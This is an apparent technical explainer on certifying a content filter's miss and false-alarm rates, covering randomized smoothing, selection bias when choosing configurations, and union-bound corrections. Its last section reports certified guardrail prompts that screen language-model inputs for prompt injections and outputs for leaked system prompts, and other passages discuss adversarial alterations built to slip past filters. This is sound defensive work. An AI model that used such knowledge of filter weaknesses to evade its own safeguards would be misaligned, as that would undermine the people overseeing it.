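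The number of copies determines the computing bill. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, put the usual number at 10,000 to 100,000 per image and find that 10 to 100 times fewer commonly reduce the radius by only about 20%. By their approximation, the lower bound lies below the true share by roughly

z √( p(1 − p)/n )

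where n is now the number of copies and z is 3.09 for a = 0.1%. For an image with p = 97% and σ = 0.5, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the majority-vote radius from 0.93 to 0.84. The photo site needs 5 million runs of the network for 1,000 images, 5 noise levels and 1,000 copies each. The 20 thresholds add nothing, because they all use the same votes.

### Adding the certificate's own errors to the count

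Each of the 1,000 images has a certificate that may be wrong with probability a. With a = 0.1%, one false certificate among the images would be unsurprising if many of them were vulnerable. The bound on the robust FNR has to allow for this, but the allowance is small.

Let q be the probability that a random prohibited image fails to earn a certificate, where both the image and the noise are random. If an image is a robust miss, its ideal score is below the required 93.6%. The procedure certifies such an image only when the lower bound exceeds the true share, which happens with probability at most a. So at least a share 1 − a of all robust misses remain uncertified:

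q ≥ (1 − a) × robust FNR

Dividing by 1 − a gives

robust FNR ≤ q/(1 − a) ≤ q + a

where the last step holds whenever q is at most 1 − a. The operator doesn't know q, but can count the uncertified images. The count k is binomial with probability q, because each image has its own independent noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

robust FNR ≤ U(k) + a

If 12 images remain uncertified and a is 0.1%, the sum is 2.04%, just above the 2% target. The sharper form, U(k)/(1 − a), gives 1.94%, which meets the target. With this form, a need not be tiny. At a = 5% it gives 2.04%, so a certificate that may fail once in 20 times adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the bound.

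The alternative is a union bound over the images, which makes it probable that all 1,000 certificates are correct. To keep the chance of any false certificate to at most 1%, each may fail with probability at most 0.001%. The count of uncertified images is then at least the count of robust misses, so U(k) applies directly, with a total failure probability of δ + 1%. The stricter lower bounds make each certificate harder to obtain. The table gives the requirements for σ = 0.5, radius 0.5 and threshold 0.70.

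| Failure probability per image | Votes needed out of 1,000 | Fewest copies that can certify any image |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 960 | 105 |
| 0.001% (union bound) | 968 | 175 |

The last column assumes a unanimous vote. With 1,000 noisy copies, the union bound weakens the certificates only slightly, but with 100 it would leave every image uncertified. The bound is worth using only for someone who wants to rely on every individual certificate, because a population certificate requires only a low overall failure rate. Zargarbashi and colleagues use both approaches. They add a 0.1% failure rate to a 5% target to get 5.1%, and in a variant that draws more noisy copies, they split the failure probability equally among the calibration images.

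The allowance a assumes that the operator knows which label to count before seeing the votes. For the image filter, that label is always "prohibited". Seferis and colleagues describe a procedure that uses the same noisy copies to determine both the winning label and the lower bound on its share. With two labels and an even split, either label could win with a falsely high bound, so the chance of a false certificate can reach 2a. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this by using 50 copies to pick the label and another 1,950 to certify it.

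The site's filter only estimates the ideal score, using 1,000 noisy copies of the image. If an altered image had an ideal score of exactly 0.70, the filter would measure a score below 0.70 about half the time. The operator can allow for this error by certifying against a threshold of 0.75 while flagging at 0.70, which raises the ideal score that an image needs from 93.6% to 95.3%. An alteration of a robust image then gets through with probability below 1 in 5,000 per submission, and the operator adds this probability to the bound. The filter has to draw fresh noise for each submission so that the adversary can't choose an alteration to suit the noise.

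### What a larger radius costs in false positives

A certificate for a larger radius covers a stronger adversary, but it makes the filter block more permitted images. Under the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.70, a prohibited image with an ideal score of 93.6% stays blocked under any perturbation up to a distance of 0.5. To keep the same image blocked up to a distance of 1.0, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.32. The site would then block any permitted image that the network mistakes for a prohibited one in at least 32% of its noisy copies.

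Zhang and colleagues measured this drawback for a detector that works alongside a classifier and refuses suspicious inputs. Their certificate guarantees that the detector refuses every altered input within the radius that changes the classifier's answer. The argument uses the margin, the gap between the network's top output and its second-highest. An alteration that changes the answer must cross the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, and the radius limits how far past the boundary it can go. If the network has a small Lipschitz constant, the margin of the altered input must therefore be small too. The detector refuses every input whose margin is below a limit proportional to the radius, including harmless ones.

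They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant of 1. The detector caught every successful attack, as it must, but with the following drawback.

| Certified radius | Harmless images refused |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

These rates are for one network, and a more accurate one could do better. Zhang and colleagues also report that their rule refuses far fewer harmless images than a rule that refuses any input whose certified radius is below the target. That second rule refused 22.0% at radius 0.1 and 59.0% at radius 0.3. But the two rules seem to be the same under the paper's definitions, since the certified radius is the margin divided by a constant. The difference in refusal rates presumably comes from how each calculation obtains the radius, so it is weak evidence that the new rule is better.

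For ordinary networks, with no usable Lipschitz constant, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local constant around each input. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG16 network, the resulting detectors rejected all the attacks in the main test, but they also rejected about 30% of harmless images at radius 0.1 and 93% at radius 0.5. The estimate was large enough to prove detection for only 62% to 83% of the attacks, depending on the radius and the detector. Checking this requires the unaltered original, which a site doesn't have when an altered image arrives. These percentages therefore describe attacks that the experimenters generated, and they can't replace a certificate's count of per-image worst cases.

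Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, can reduce the share of harmless images that a detector refuses. After this training, one of the detectors refused 32% of harmless images at radius 0.5 instead of 94%, and it still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

### Cheaper certificates for live uploads

The photo site computes its population certificate once, so a few million runs of the network may be practical. Certifying every live upload is less practical, since each one takes 2,000 runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a proxy certificate, which runs the network on a single noisy copy of the input and approves the decision if the network's confidence exceeds a cut-off. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an input whose predicted label an adversary has changed. The method keeps the average rate of false approvals at or below α, which was 5% in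 their experiments.

To set the cut-off, the method runs the full smoothing certificate once on each of 200 to 500 unlabeled calibration images. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to a false approval, so the method takes the lowest cut-off at which the proxy rarely approves noisy copies of them. The approval rate on these copies has to be below α = 5%, because an adversary can shift a live image towards approval. The smoothing formula gives the stricter limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), where r is the radius and σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. A sample of 500 calibration images is too small to establish a rate of 0.08%, which would explain why the basic method has no results at radius 0.75.

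On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Certification took one run instead of 1,950, but finding the label still took 50, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved only 29% of images, compared with 55% for full smoothing. An operator can also run the full certificate when the proxy doesn't approve an image. At radius 0.14, this raised approvals to 72% of images but took 829 runs on average.

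The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The 5% limit holds only on average, and in one setting the measured rate was 5.8%. It also allows errors among approved images that a smoothing certificate would almost never make. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for uses that can tolerate this, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs need the computationally intensive check. With either method, an operator who certifies live inputs receives the altered image and must cover every original that could have produced it. If the adversary can change an image by up to a fixed distance, those originals lie in a ball of the same radius around the received image. If the adversary can insert words into a text, the operator has to consider deletions from the received text.

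Robust conformal prediction applies worst-case analysis to classifiers that return a set of labels meant to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. It replaces each calibration example's score with a proven lower bound over B(x) before picking the cut-off, so the guarantee also holds for altered inputs. Computing those bounds by smoothing used to take around 10,000 noisy copies per input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10 by recording only whether each noisy score passes a cut-off, which permits the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single noisy copy. It calibrates to a coverage above 90% and applies the smoothing formula to the coverage probability itself, so that coverage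 stays at 90% or more under attack. Both papers give average guarantees, and the single-copy version also averages over the noise, so an adversary who knew the noise in advance could defeat it.

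## How much does choosing a configuration on the calibration data distort the error rate?

Suppose the operator of the image filter runs all 100 configurations on the same 1,000 prohibited images and keeps the one with the fewest misses. Usually, that configuration has the fewest misses partly because its true miss rate is low and partly because it happened to do well on these images. Its miss count therefore no longer follows a binomial distribution with its true miss rate. The count tends to be too low, as does any bound computed from it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

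The distortion comes from choosing among configurations, not from the individual counts. *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for deciding whether to accept an updated model, explains that a validation score is unbiased for one model fixed in advance, but the score of a selected model is the best of many noisy scores. The bias doesn't depend on training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that when people compare several prompts on labeled data and keep the one that scores highest, the winning prompt's score is biased upwards even though the language model's parameters never change.

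### Fifty equally good configurations

Suppose 50 configurations, each with a true miss rate of 5%, are tested on 200 attack examples. Each configuration misses 10 examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. This example assumes that the configurations' mistakes are independent, which makes the arithmetic easy and the distortion large.

The lowest of the 50 counts is above j only if all 50 counts are above j. If F(j) is the binomial probability of j or fewer misses for one configuration, then

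P( lowest count > j ) = (1 − F(j))^50

The lowest count averages 3.8 misses, which is the sum of these probabilities over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The winner appears to have a miss rate of 1.9%, although its true rate is 5%. On 200 fresh attack examples it would miss 10 on average, like the other 49.

A confidence bound does not absorb the difference. With 200 examples, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound falls below 5% when a configuration misses 4 or fewer. For a configuration named in advance, this happens with probability F(4) = 2.6%, comfortably within the allowed 5%. The chance that it happens to at least one of the 50 is

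1 − (1 − 0.0264)^50 = 74%

The chosen configuration has the lowest error count and therefore the lowest bound, so if any of the 50 bounds is false, its bound is false too.

| Misses by the winner | Chance | 95% bound computed from that count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 11.0% | 3.1% or less |
| 3 | 25.5% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 5.2% |
| 6 or more | 4.0% | 5.8% or more |

The first three rows are false certificates. An operator who follows this procedure and reports "95% confidence" is right about one time in four. (A union bound repairs this by demanding stronger evidence from each configuration.)

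All 50 configurations here are equally good, so choosing the winner did no harm in itself. But its reported error rate is too low, so an operator with a 4.5% target would deploy a filter whose true error rate is above the target.

### General limits on the distortion

Write p_j for the true miss rate of configuration j and p̂_j for the rate observed on n calibration examples. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) sets two quantities side by side, the average of the lowest observed error and the lowest true error. They always stand in the same order:

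E[ min p̂_j ] ≤ min p_j

The configuration with the lowest true error rate, min p_j, has an observed rate that averages min p_j. The lowest observed rate across all configurations is never higher than this one, so its average is at most min p_j.

The gap between the two sides also has an upper limit:

min p_j − E[ min p̂_j ] ≤ √( ln K / (2n) )

The gap is at most the average of the largest shortfall p_j − p̂_j among the K configurations. Each shortfall has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ = 1/(2√n), which is the largest standard deviation an average of n yes-or-no outcomes can have. The largest of K such variables averages at most σ√(2 ln K), and substituting for σ gives the formula. The same limit applies to how much the chosen configuration's observed rate understates its true rate on average. Neither result requires the configurations to be independent.

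For 50 configurations and 200 examples, the formula limits the gap to 9.9 percentage points, far more than the actual 3.1. Most of the slack comes from using a σ that suits error rates near 50%, as in Hoeffding's inequality. With the actual standard deviation at a 5% miss rate, 1.54 points, the limit drops to 4.3 points. The limit grows slowly with the number of configurations because that number enters through a logarithm. Going from 50 configurations to 5,000 raises the limit by less than half.

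For certificates, the chance of a false bound is the more important quantity. If each bound is false with probability q and the configurations are independent, then at least one of the K bounds is false with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

This grows much faster. At q = 2.6% it is 23% for 10 configurations and 93% for 100.

These figures assume configurations with equal true rates, which is close to the worst case. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in randomized experiments, found in simulations that the bias is largest with small samples, large noise and near-ties, and that it shrinks as the gap between candidates grows. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) likewise singles out cases with many close competitors. If one of the 50 configurations has a true miss rate of 2% and the other 49 have 10%, the good one has the lowest miss count, with no ties, in about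 99% of calibration sets, and selection barely distorts its count. But an operator who has already tuned a filter will usually be comparing configurations with nearly equal true rates.

Measurements on language models are consistent with this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the rewrite that scores best on a selection set of 8 to 256 items. It compared the winner's measured advantage with its true advantage, estimated on items not used for selection. Across nine settings, the measured advantage exceeded the true one by about as much as a model of the sampling noise predicts. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly evaluated a fixed set of prompts under varied conditions and found that their ranking changed substantially, particularly on small subsets of the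 data.

### Configurations that make the same mistakes

If all 50 configurations are copies of one filter, they miss the same images, so choosing among them has no effect. The bound is false with probability 2.6%, as for a single configuration. The table shows intermediate cases, where the 50 configurations are split into independent groups of equal size and those within a group are identical.

| Independent groups among the 50 | Average lowest count out of 200 | Chance of at least one false bound |
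|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 23.5% |
| 50 | 3.8 | 73.8% |

Real configurations often differ on only a few images. If two configurations each have a 5% miss rate, each averages 10 misses in 200 images. The lower of their two miss counts averages 8.3 if their mistakes are independent, and 9.5 if they disagree on only 1% of images.

The thresholds of the image filter are even more closely related. At a given noise level, any prohibited image that gets through at a threshold of 0.70 also gets through at 0.75. Among the thresholds whose true miss rate is above 2%, if the lowest exceeds the 12 misses that a 2% target allows, all the others do too. Testing all 20 thresholds is therefore no more likely to produce a false pass than testing that one, and the probability at that noise level stays at about 3.8% or less. The filter can make different mistakes at different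 noise levels. If the five levels were independent, the probability of a false pass somewhere in the grid could reach 18%. For 100 independent configurations with true miss rates just above 2%, it would be 98%.

Unrelated models or differently worded prompts make more nearly independent mistakes, though some images are hard for all of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured the overlap for 66 well-known ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, whereas independent mistakes would have given 62%. The paper also calculates that, ignoring this similarity, one could test about 257,000 models on 50,000 images and still know every model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Accounting for the similarity raises that number roughly fourfold. But under the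 square-root formula, a fourfold change in such a large K alters the margin by only about 5%.

When errors are rare, classifiers agree on most inputs even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, two filters that each miss 5% of prohibited images agree on 90.5% of them if their misses are independent. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 random candidates from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. These agreed on 97.5% of images, but even independent mistakes would have produced 93.8% agreement. The number of misses that configurations share is therefore a better guide than their agreement rate to how much choosing among them could distort the miss count.

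In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the distortion in their own program, which searches for a good model for a given table of data within 60 seconds. The program originally scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. On 513 data sets it appeared to beat two established programs, winning 57.1% of the comparisons. Zhang and Zhao later reran the search and compared the best test score with the test score of the candidate they would have chosen using a separate validation set. On classification tasks the difference averaged 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of the 1.30 points estimated from σ√(2 ln K).

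They attribute most of that discrepancy to shared test examples. If a test set happens to be easy, every candidate's score rises, and this shared rise doesn't affect which candidate the program picks. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because the formula measures the excess over a typical candidate, while their measurement starts from a candidate that is already well chosen. The difference also varied widely around the average. It was exactly zero on two thirds of the data sets, because both methods picked the same model or an equally good one, but it reached 3.25 points on one.

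The distortion grew with the number of candidates tried, from 0.11 points after two to 0.27 after 80, although few searches tried that many. The distortion explained only part of the program's apparent success. On 104 data sets, selecting on the validation set instead of the test set lowered the win rate from 37.5% to 32.7%. Most of the rest of the drop from the original results came from giving all the programs equal computing time.

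The cancellation only partly helps a certificate. A calibration set that happens to be easy for every configuration doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it still makes the chosen configuration's bound too low. The plain bound's failure probability δ already accounts for that kind of luck, but not for the additional luck that favors the chosen configuration over the others.

### Choosing the lowest false-positive rate

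Choosing a configuration can favor lucky miss counts even if the operator never minimizes misses. Suppose the operator discards every configuration whose measured FNR is too high, then picks the one with the lowest FPR from the rest. A configuration whose true FNR is too high can pass the first step by luck. Such configurations often have the lowest FPRs, because a filter that blocks less tends to raise fewer false alarms and miss more.

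Suppose that 5 of the photo site's configurations have a true FNR of 1% and an FPR of 3%. Another 20, independent of each other, have a true FNR just above 2% and an FPR of 1%. The operator keeps only configurations with 12 or fewer misses, as the 2% target requires. Each of the 20 has a 3.8% chance of passing, and at least one passes in 54% of calibration sets. When one does, the operator almost always chooses it, because it wrongly flags about 10 of the 1,000 permitted images, while each configuration with a 1% FNR flags about 30. The operator therefore reports a false certificate more than half the time, even though the final choice is based only on false positives.

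The FNR requirement causes the distortion. If the operator chose a configuration only by its FPR on the permitted images, the choice would be independent of the prohibited images, which are a separate random sample. The chosen configuration's miss count would still be binomial and the plain bound would hold, though the FNR might well be too high.

### A threshold set at the observed limit

Related thresholds limit the distortion only if the operator leaves a margin for sampling error. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, which left no margin, only about half of the chosen thresholds kept the error rate within the 5% limit. Each data set held 1,000 examples, divided about equally between two classes. The scores followed normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for the class whose errors they wanted to limit and at 2 for the other. The scores needed no training,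 so only the threshold was chosen from the data.

The chosen threshold misclassified about 25 of the roughly 500 examples in the protected class, or about 5%. The true error rate at such a threshold is about as likely to be above 5% as below. The photo site would have the same problem if it raised its threshold until the filter missed exactly 20 of 1,000 prohibited images and then claimed an FNR of at most 2%.

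Cross-validation did not help. Tong and colleagues split the protected class into five parts and averaged the error rates from each part, but again only about half of the thresholds met the limit. With no model to train, the average over five equal parts is the same as the overall observed rate, so the procedure repeats the original calculation.

In a further simulation they took the candidate thresholds from 1,000 training sets and measured the error rates on 1,000 separate test sets. For each pair they chose the threshold at which the observed error rate on the test set reached 5%, or the next stricter one. No chosen threshold had an observed rate above 5%, but about 30% had a true rate above it. This figure is presumably lower because stepping to a stricter threshold left a small margin. Separate training data didn't prevent the failure, because they still used the same test set to choose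 the threshold and to check its error rate. With their own, stricter rule, the true rate exceeded 5% in fewer than 5% of cases.

### Intervals reported after a search

Reports often give an exact interval for a result without mentioning that the same data guided the choice of configuration. Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026) are more careful in *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*. In their system, a language model agent searches for watermark settings that suit a provider's written rules, with up to five rounds of proposals and measurements. A watermark detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags. They set each detector's threshold on 5,000 unwatermarked texts, aiming for an FPR of 1%, and measured the FPR on another 5,000.

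The measured rates ranged from 0.88% to 1.14%. The detector that the agent selected for requests prone to misuse had a rate of 1.04%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.78% to 1.36%. But the agent had seen the measurements on these texts while choosing settings. Aremu and colleagues therefore call the intervals "descriptive, not guarantees after adaptive selection", and say that an independent assessment would need a fresh set of unwatermarked texts.

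The distortion in this case is probably small. At an FPR of 1%, the rate observed on 5,000 texts has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. If the agent had chosen only by FPR and taken the lowest of five independent rates, the result would have been about 0.16 points too low on average. The agent was also pursuing other goals, such as detection and text quality, so the distortion is probably smaller than that.

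## How does the union bound restore the guarantee, and what does it cost?

The operator can choose freely among the 100 configurations if they compute every Clopper–Pearson bound with failure probability δ/K instead of δ, which requires stronger evidence for each configuration. For K = 100 and δ = 5%, each bound may fail with probability 0.05%. Statisticians call dividing δ by K the Bonferroni correction.

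The proof is short. Let p_j be the true FNR of configuration j, let U_j be its upper bound at level δ/K, and let E_j be the event that U_j is too low. Then

P( E_j ) = P( p_j > U_j ) ≤ δ/K

P( E_1 or E_2 or … or E_K ) ≤ P( E_1 ) + … + P( E_K ) ≤ K × δ/K = δ

The second line is the union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the K bounds is too low, including the bound for the chosen configuration.

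The proof does not depend on how the operator chooses a configuration. The operator may pick the one with the fewest misses, the one with the fewest false alarms, or one they came to prefer after looking through the missed images. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applies the same argument to audits of how much a model reveals about its training data. It requires a finite grid of thresholds fixed independently of the data, and the auditor may then pick the threshold with the best observed trade-off without further correction.

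The configurations don't have to be independent. If several bounds tend to fail together, the sum of their failure probabilities counts the overlap more than once, so it overstates the chance that any bound fails and the guarantee still holds. All 100 configurations can therefore share the same 1,000 prohibited images, although the images must still be independent draws. Knowing that the configurations were independent would gain an operator almost nothing. The Šidák correction, which is exact in that case, allows each bound a failure probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K), which is 0.0513% here instead of 0.05%.

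### The 50 configurations, corrected

In the earlier example of 50 configurations with a true miss rate of 5%, the uncorrected procedure gave a false certificate 74% of the time. The union bound lowers the level for each configuration to 0.05/50 = 0.001.

| Misses in 200 | Bound for a configuration named in advance | Bound for one of 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
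| 2 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 7.2% |

Only a configuration with 0 or 1 misses now gets a bound below 5%. Each configuration has a 0.04% chance of this, so the chance that any of the 50 bounds is false is about 2%. Allowing a second miss would raise the total above the permitted 5%.

The correction makes the bound valid again, but the selected configuration's observed miss rate still underestimates its true miss rate on average. A report should therefore give the corrected bound next to the observed rate.

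### Certifying both error rates

An operator who wants certificates for both the FNR and the FPR needs two bounds per configuration, or 2K in all. If the operator computes each one at level δ/(2K), all 2K hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), which tests whether particular records were in a model's training data, divides δ the same way for K thresholds and two error types. The image filter needs 200 bounds, each at level 0.025%.

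| Misses in 1,000 | One fixed configuration, FNR only | 100 configurations, FNR only | 100 configurations, FNR and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.76% | 0.83% |
| 6 | 1.18% | 1.89% | 1.99% |
| 12 | 1.94% | 2.80% | 2.91% |

Covering the second error rate loosens the bounds much less than covering the other 99 configurations. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of when to restore industrial images automatically, divided δ = 10% equally between two risks and measured the effect on one set of results. Without the division, the largest bound would have been 15.7% instead of 16.7%, and the run would still have failed on both risks.

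Suppose the photo site's targets are an FNR of 2% and an FPR of 5%. A configuration now qualifies if it misses at most 6 of the 1,000 prohibited images and wrongly flags at most 27 of the 1,000 permitted ones. For a single configuration chosen in advance, the limits would be 11 and 36.

The same limits apply to the robust FNR, with the count of misses replaced by the count of images that have no smoothing certificate. The operator does not have to divide a, the failure probability of the individual image certificates, by K, because the allowance for a comes from an inequality between two true rates that holds for every configuration, whatever the calibration data. With 6 uncertified images and a = 0.1%, the bound on the robust FNR is still 1.99%.

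In the earlier example of 5 good configurations and 20 with a true FNR just above 2%, at least one of the 20 passed, and so received a false certificate, in 54% of calibration sets. With a limit of 6 misses, this happens in less than 0.5% of them. But each good configuration also passes in only 13% of calibration sets, down from 79%. If the five make independent mistakes, at least one of them passes about half the time, so the operator has to abstain about half the time.

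### Dividing δ unequally

The K shares of δ can be unequal, and the proof still holds as long as they sum to at most δ. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state their certificate for a list of candidates in this general form. The operator has to fix the shares before seeing the calibration labels, because giving more of δ to whichever configuration did best would be another way of using the data to choose.

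Unequal shares help when earlier experiments point to a favorite. Suppose the operator wants only an FNR certificate, gives half of δ to one configuration that did well on separate data, and divides the other half equally among the remaining 99. The favorite's bound is now at level 2.5%, so it can miss up to 11 images and still meet the 2% target. If its true miss rate is 1%, it passes in 70% of calibration sets, compared with 13% under equal shares. The level for each of the others falls by half, to about 0.025%, but in this case they can still miss up to 6 images, the same number as before.

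The operator can also divide δ unequally between the two error rates. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest this for a certificate built from two samples, when one of them contributes most of the uncertainty. It would not help the photo site, because allowing a seventh miss requires a level of at least 0.071% for each configuration, and even assigning the whole 5% to the miss rate would give each of the 100 configurations only 0.05%.

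### When no configuration meets both targets

Sometimes every threshold that is low enough to catch the prohibited images blocks too many permitted ones. Suppose that at one noise level, a threshold of 0.60 gives 6 misses and 70 false alarms, while a threshold of 0.75 gives 20 misses and 25 false alarms. The first meets only the FNR target and the second only the FPR target. If no other configuration meets both targets, the procedure abstains.

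The filter may be adequate even when the procedure abstains. A configuration with 12 misses has an upper bound of 2.91%, but its true rate could easily be 1.5%. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (Kumar and Kargaran, 2026) treats such cases as unresolved. It certifies the squared error of numerical predictions, and it rules out a class of predictors only if a separate lower bound on the class's best possible error exceeds the limit.

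The operator may also relax a target after seeing the results. All 200 bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, and that confidence covers every statement read from them, including "the FNR is at most 2.91%" for a configuration that missed 12 images. The site still has to decide whether it can accept that rate.

The site could also use both thresholds, allowing images that score below 0.60, blocking those that score 0.75 or more, and sending the rest to human reviewers. About 4.5% of permitted uploads would go to review. The share of prohibited images that get through without review depends only on the lower threshold, and the share of permitted images blocked without review depends only on the upper one. The bounds on both shares are already among the 200, so this option needs no further correction.

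*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also allows a classifier to leave some inputs undecided, but it controls error rates among the decided inputs. Those rates depend on both thresholds, so certifying them with a union bound would require counting every pair of thresholds, and 20 thresholds form 190 pairs at each noise level.

### The price in calibration examples

With K candidates, δ becomes δ/K in the earlier formula for the number of error-free examples that a target α requires:

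n ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln( 1/(1 − α) )

Since ln(K/δ) = ln(1/δ) + ln K, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with K. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tabulate the sample sizes for one candidate and for ten. The last two columns below apply the same formula to longer lists of candidates.

| Target | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 73 | 94 |
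| 5% | 59 | 104 | 149 | 194 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 | 377 | 491 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 757 | 986 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 | 1,517 | 1,976 |

For a 1% target, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, K, requires about 229 more examples. At 95% confidence in a single error rate, a million candidates would need 1,673 examples, less than six times as many as one candidate needs. Certifying both error rates means using 2K in place of K, and each class needs its own examples.

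The table also assumes that all candidates are tested on the same examples. In one of the audits that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe, reviewers sample separately from the items that each candidate leaves out. Ten candidates with a 1% target then require 5,280 labels, 528 for each.

The union bound increases the number of images needed by a somewhat larger factor when the filter misses a few images. A fixed configuration with an observed miss rate of 1.2% meets the 2% target with 1,000 images. If it were instead chosen from 100 candidates, it would need about 3,000 images at the same observed rate. That is about three times as many, compared with about 2.5 times in the table for a filter that misses nothing.

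The number of examples needed grows so slowly with the number of thresholds that a fine grid is often worth having. *I-CALM* (2026), a method for getting language models to decline questions when their confidence is low, certifies 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and uses the most permissive one that meets the target. According to the paper, a finer grid makes the bounds only slightly more conservative. If the photo site used 40 thresholds instead of 20 at each noise level, it would need about 9% more error-free examples, but the operator could set the threshold closer to the point where the filter stops meeting its target.

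### What counts as a candidate?

K is the number of configurations the operator could have chosen using the calibration data, including those tried and discarded. Suppose an operator tests 100 filters, keeps the five with the fewest misses, and divides δ by 5. Each of the five can then miss up to 9 of 1,000 images and still meet a 2% target. If all 100 filters have a true miss rate just above 2% and make independent mistakes, at least one of them has 9 or fewer misses in 37% of calibration sets. That filter will be among the five kept, so the certificate is false far more often than the promised 5%. Dividing δ by 100 instead reduces the 37% to about 2%.

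Configurations that the operator discards using other data don't count toward the correction. The operator could compare thousands of filters on a separate labelled set, keep five, and divide δ by 5 on the untouched calibration set. The grid of thresholds can also come from separate data. In *ShiftGuard*, the candidate thresholds are quantiles of scores on a separate set of 1,000 images. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* first uses part of its audit budget to place the thresholds, then uses the rest to measure the errors.

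A network retrained with a different random seed makes different mistakes, so each seed is a separate candidate. Three retrainings of the image filter at every noise level would give 300 configurations and 600 bounds, lowering the limit for a 2% target from 6 misses to 5. Repeating the test of one configuration with fresh noise also counts as adding a candidate if the operator can report the better result, since each repetition is another chance of getting a bound that is too low. Naming one seed and one run in advance avoids the extra correction.

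Each radius also needs its own bound, because the robust FNR at distance 0.5 and the robust FNR at distance 1.0 are different quantities with different miss counts. Reporting three radii for 100 configurations takes 300 bounds on the robust FNR, plus 100 on the ordinary FPR. Kumar and Kargaran therefore fix the list of candidates, the kinds of bounds they will report, and how much of the failure probability each one receives before they examine the calibration data.

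*ShiftGuard* certifies rules against limits of 5% and 10%, but the second limit adds nothing to the union bound's count because both comparisons use the same upper bound. The paper also computes bounds after 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images, and it counts all three sample sizes because each produces a new bound that could be false.

### Twenty prompts for a language-model guardrail

Jawad and colleagues use the correction in CPS (Certified Prompt Search), the simpler of their two procedures for choosing a guardrail's system prompt. CPS draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs an automatic prompt optimizer on each. It then tests the 20 resulting prompts on a separate set of attacks. K is 20 because the optimizer's many internal comparisons use only training data. With δ = 10%, CPS computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt at level δ/20 = 0.5%. Among the prompts whose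 bound is at or below the target, it picks the one that lets through the largest share of benign requests.

The experiment used two screening models and two collections of prompt injections. BIPIA, whose attacks are hidden in outside content, supplied 903 attacks and 897 benign examples for certification. Deepset, a smaller collection with direct attacks, supplied 149 attacks and 248 benign examples. The table shows the miss rates of the chosen prompts on separate test data.

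| Screening model and data | Target 10% | Target 20% | Target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | abstained | 5% | 16% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | abstained | abstained | 17% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | abstained | 9% | 15% |

All eight chosen prompts stayed below their targets. The Deepset figures are imprecise because that test set contains only 55 attacks, so a rate of 9% means 5 misses. In two other tasks, CPS screened a model's answers for leaked system prompts and for private information, with a target miss rate of 30%. The actual rates were 21% and 15%.

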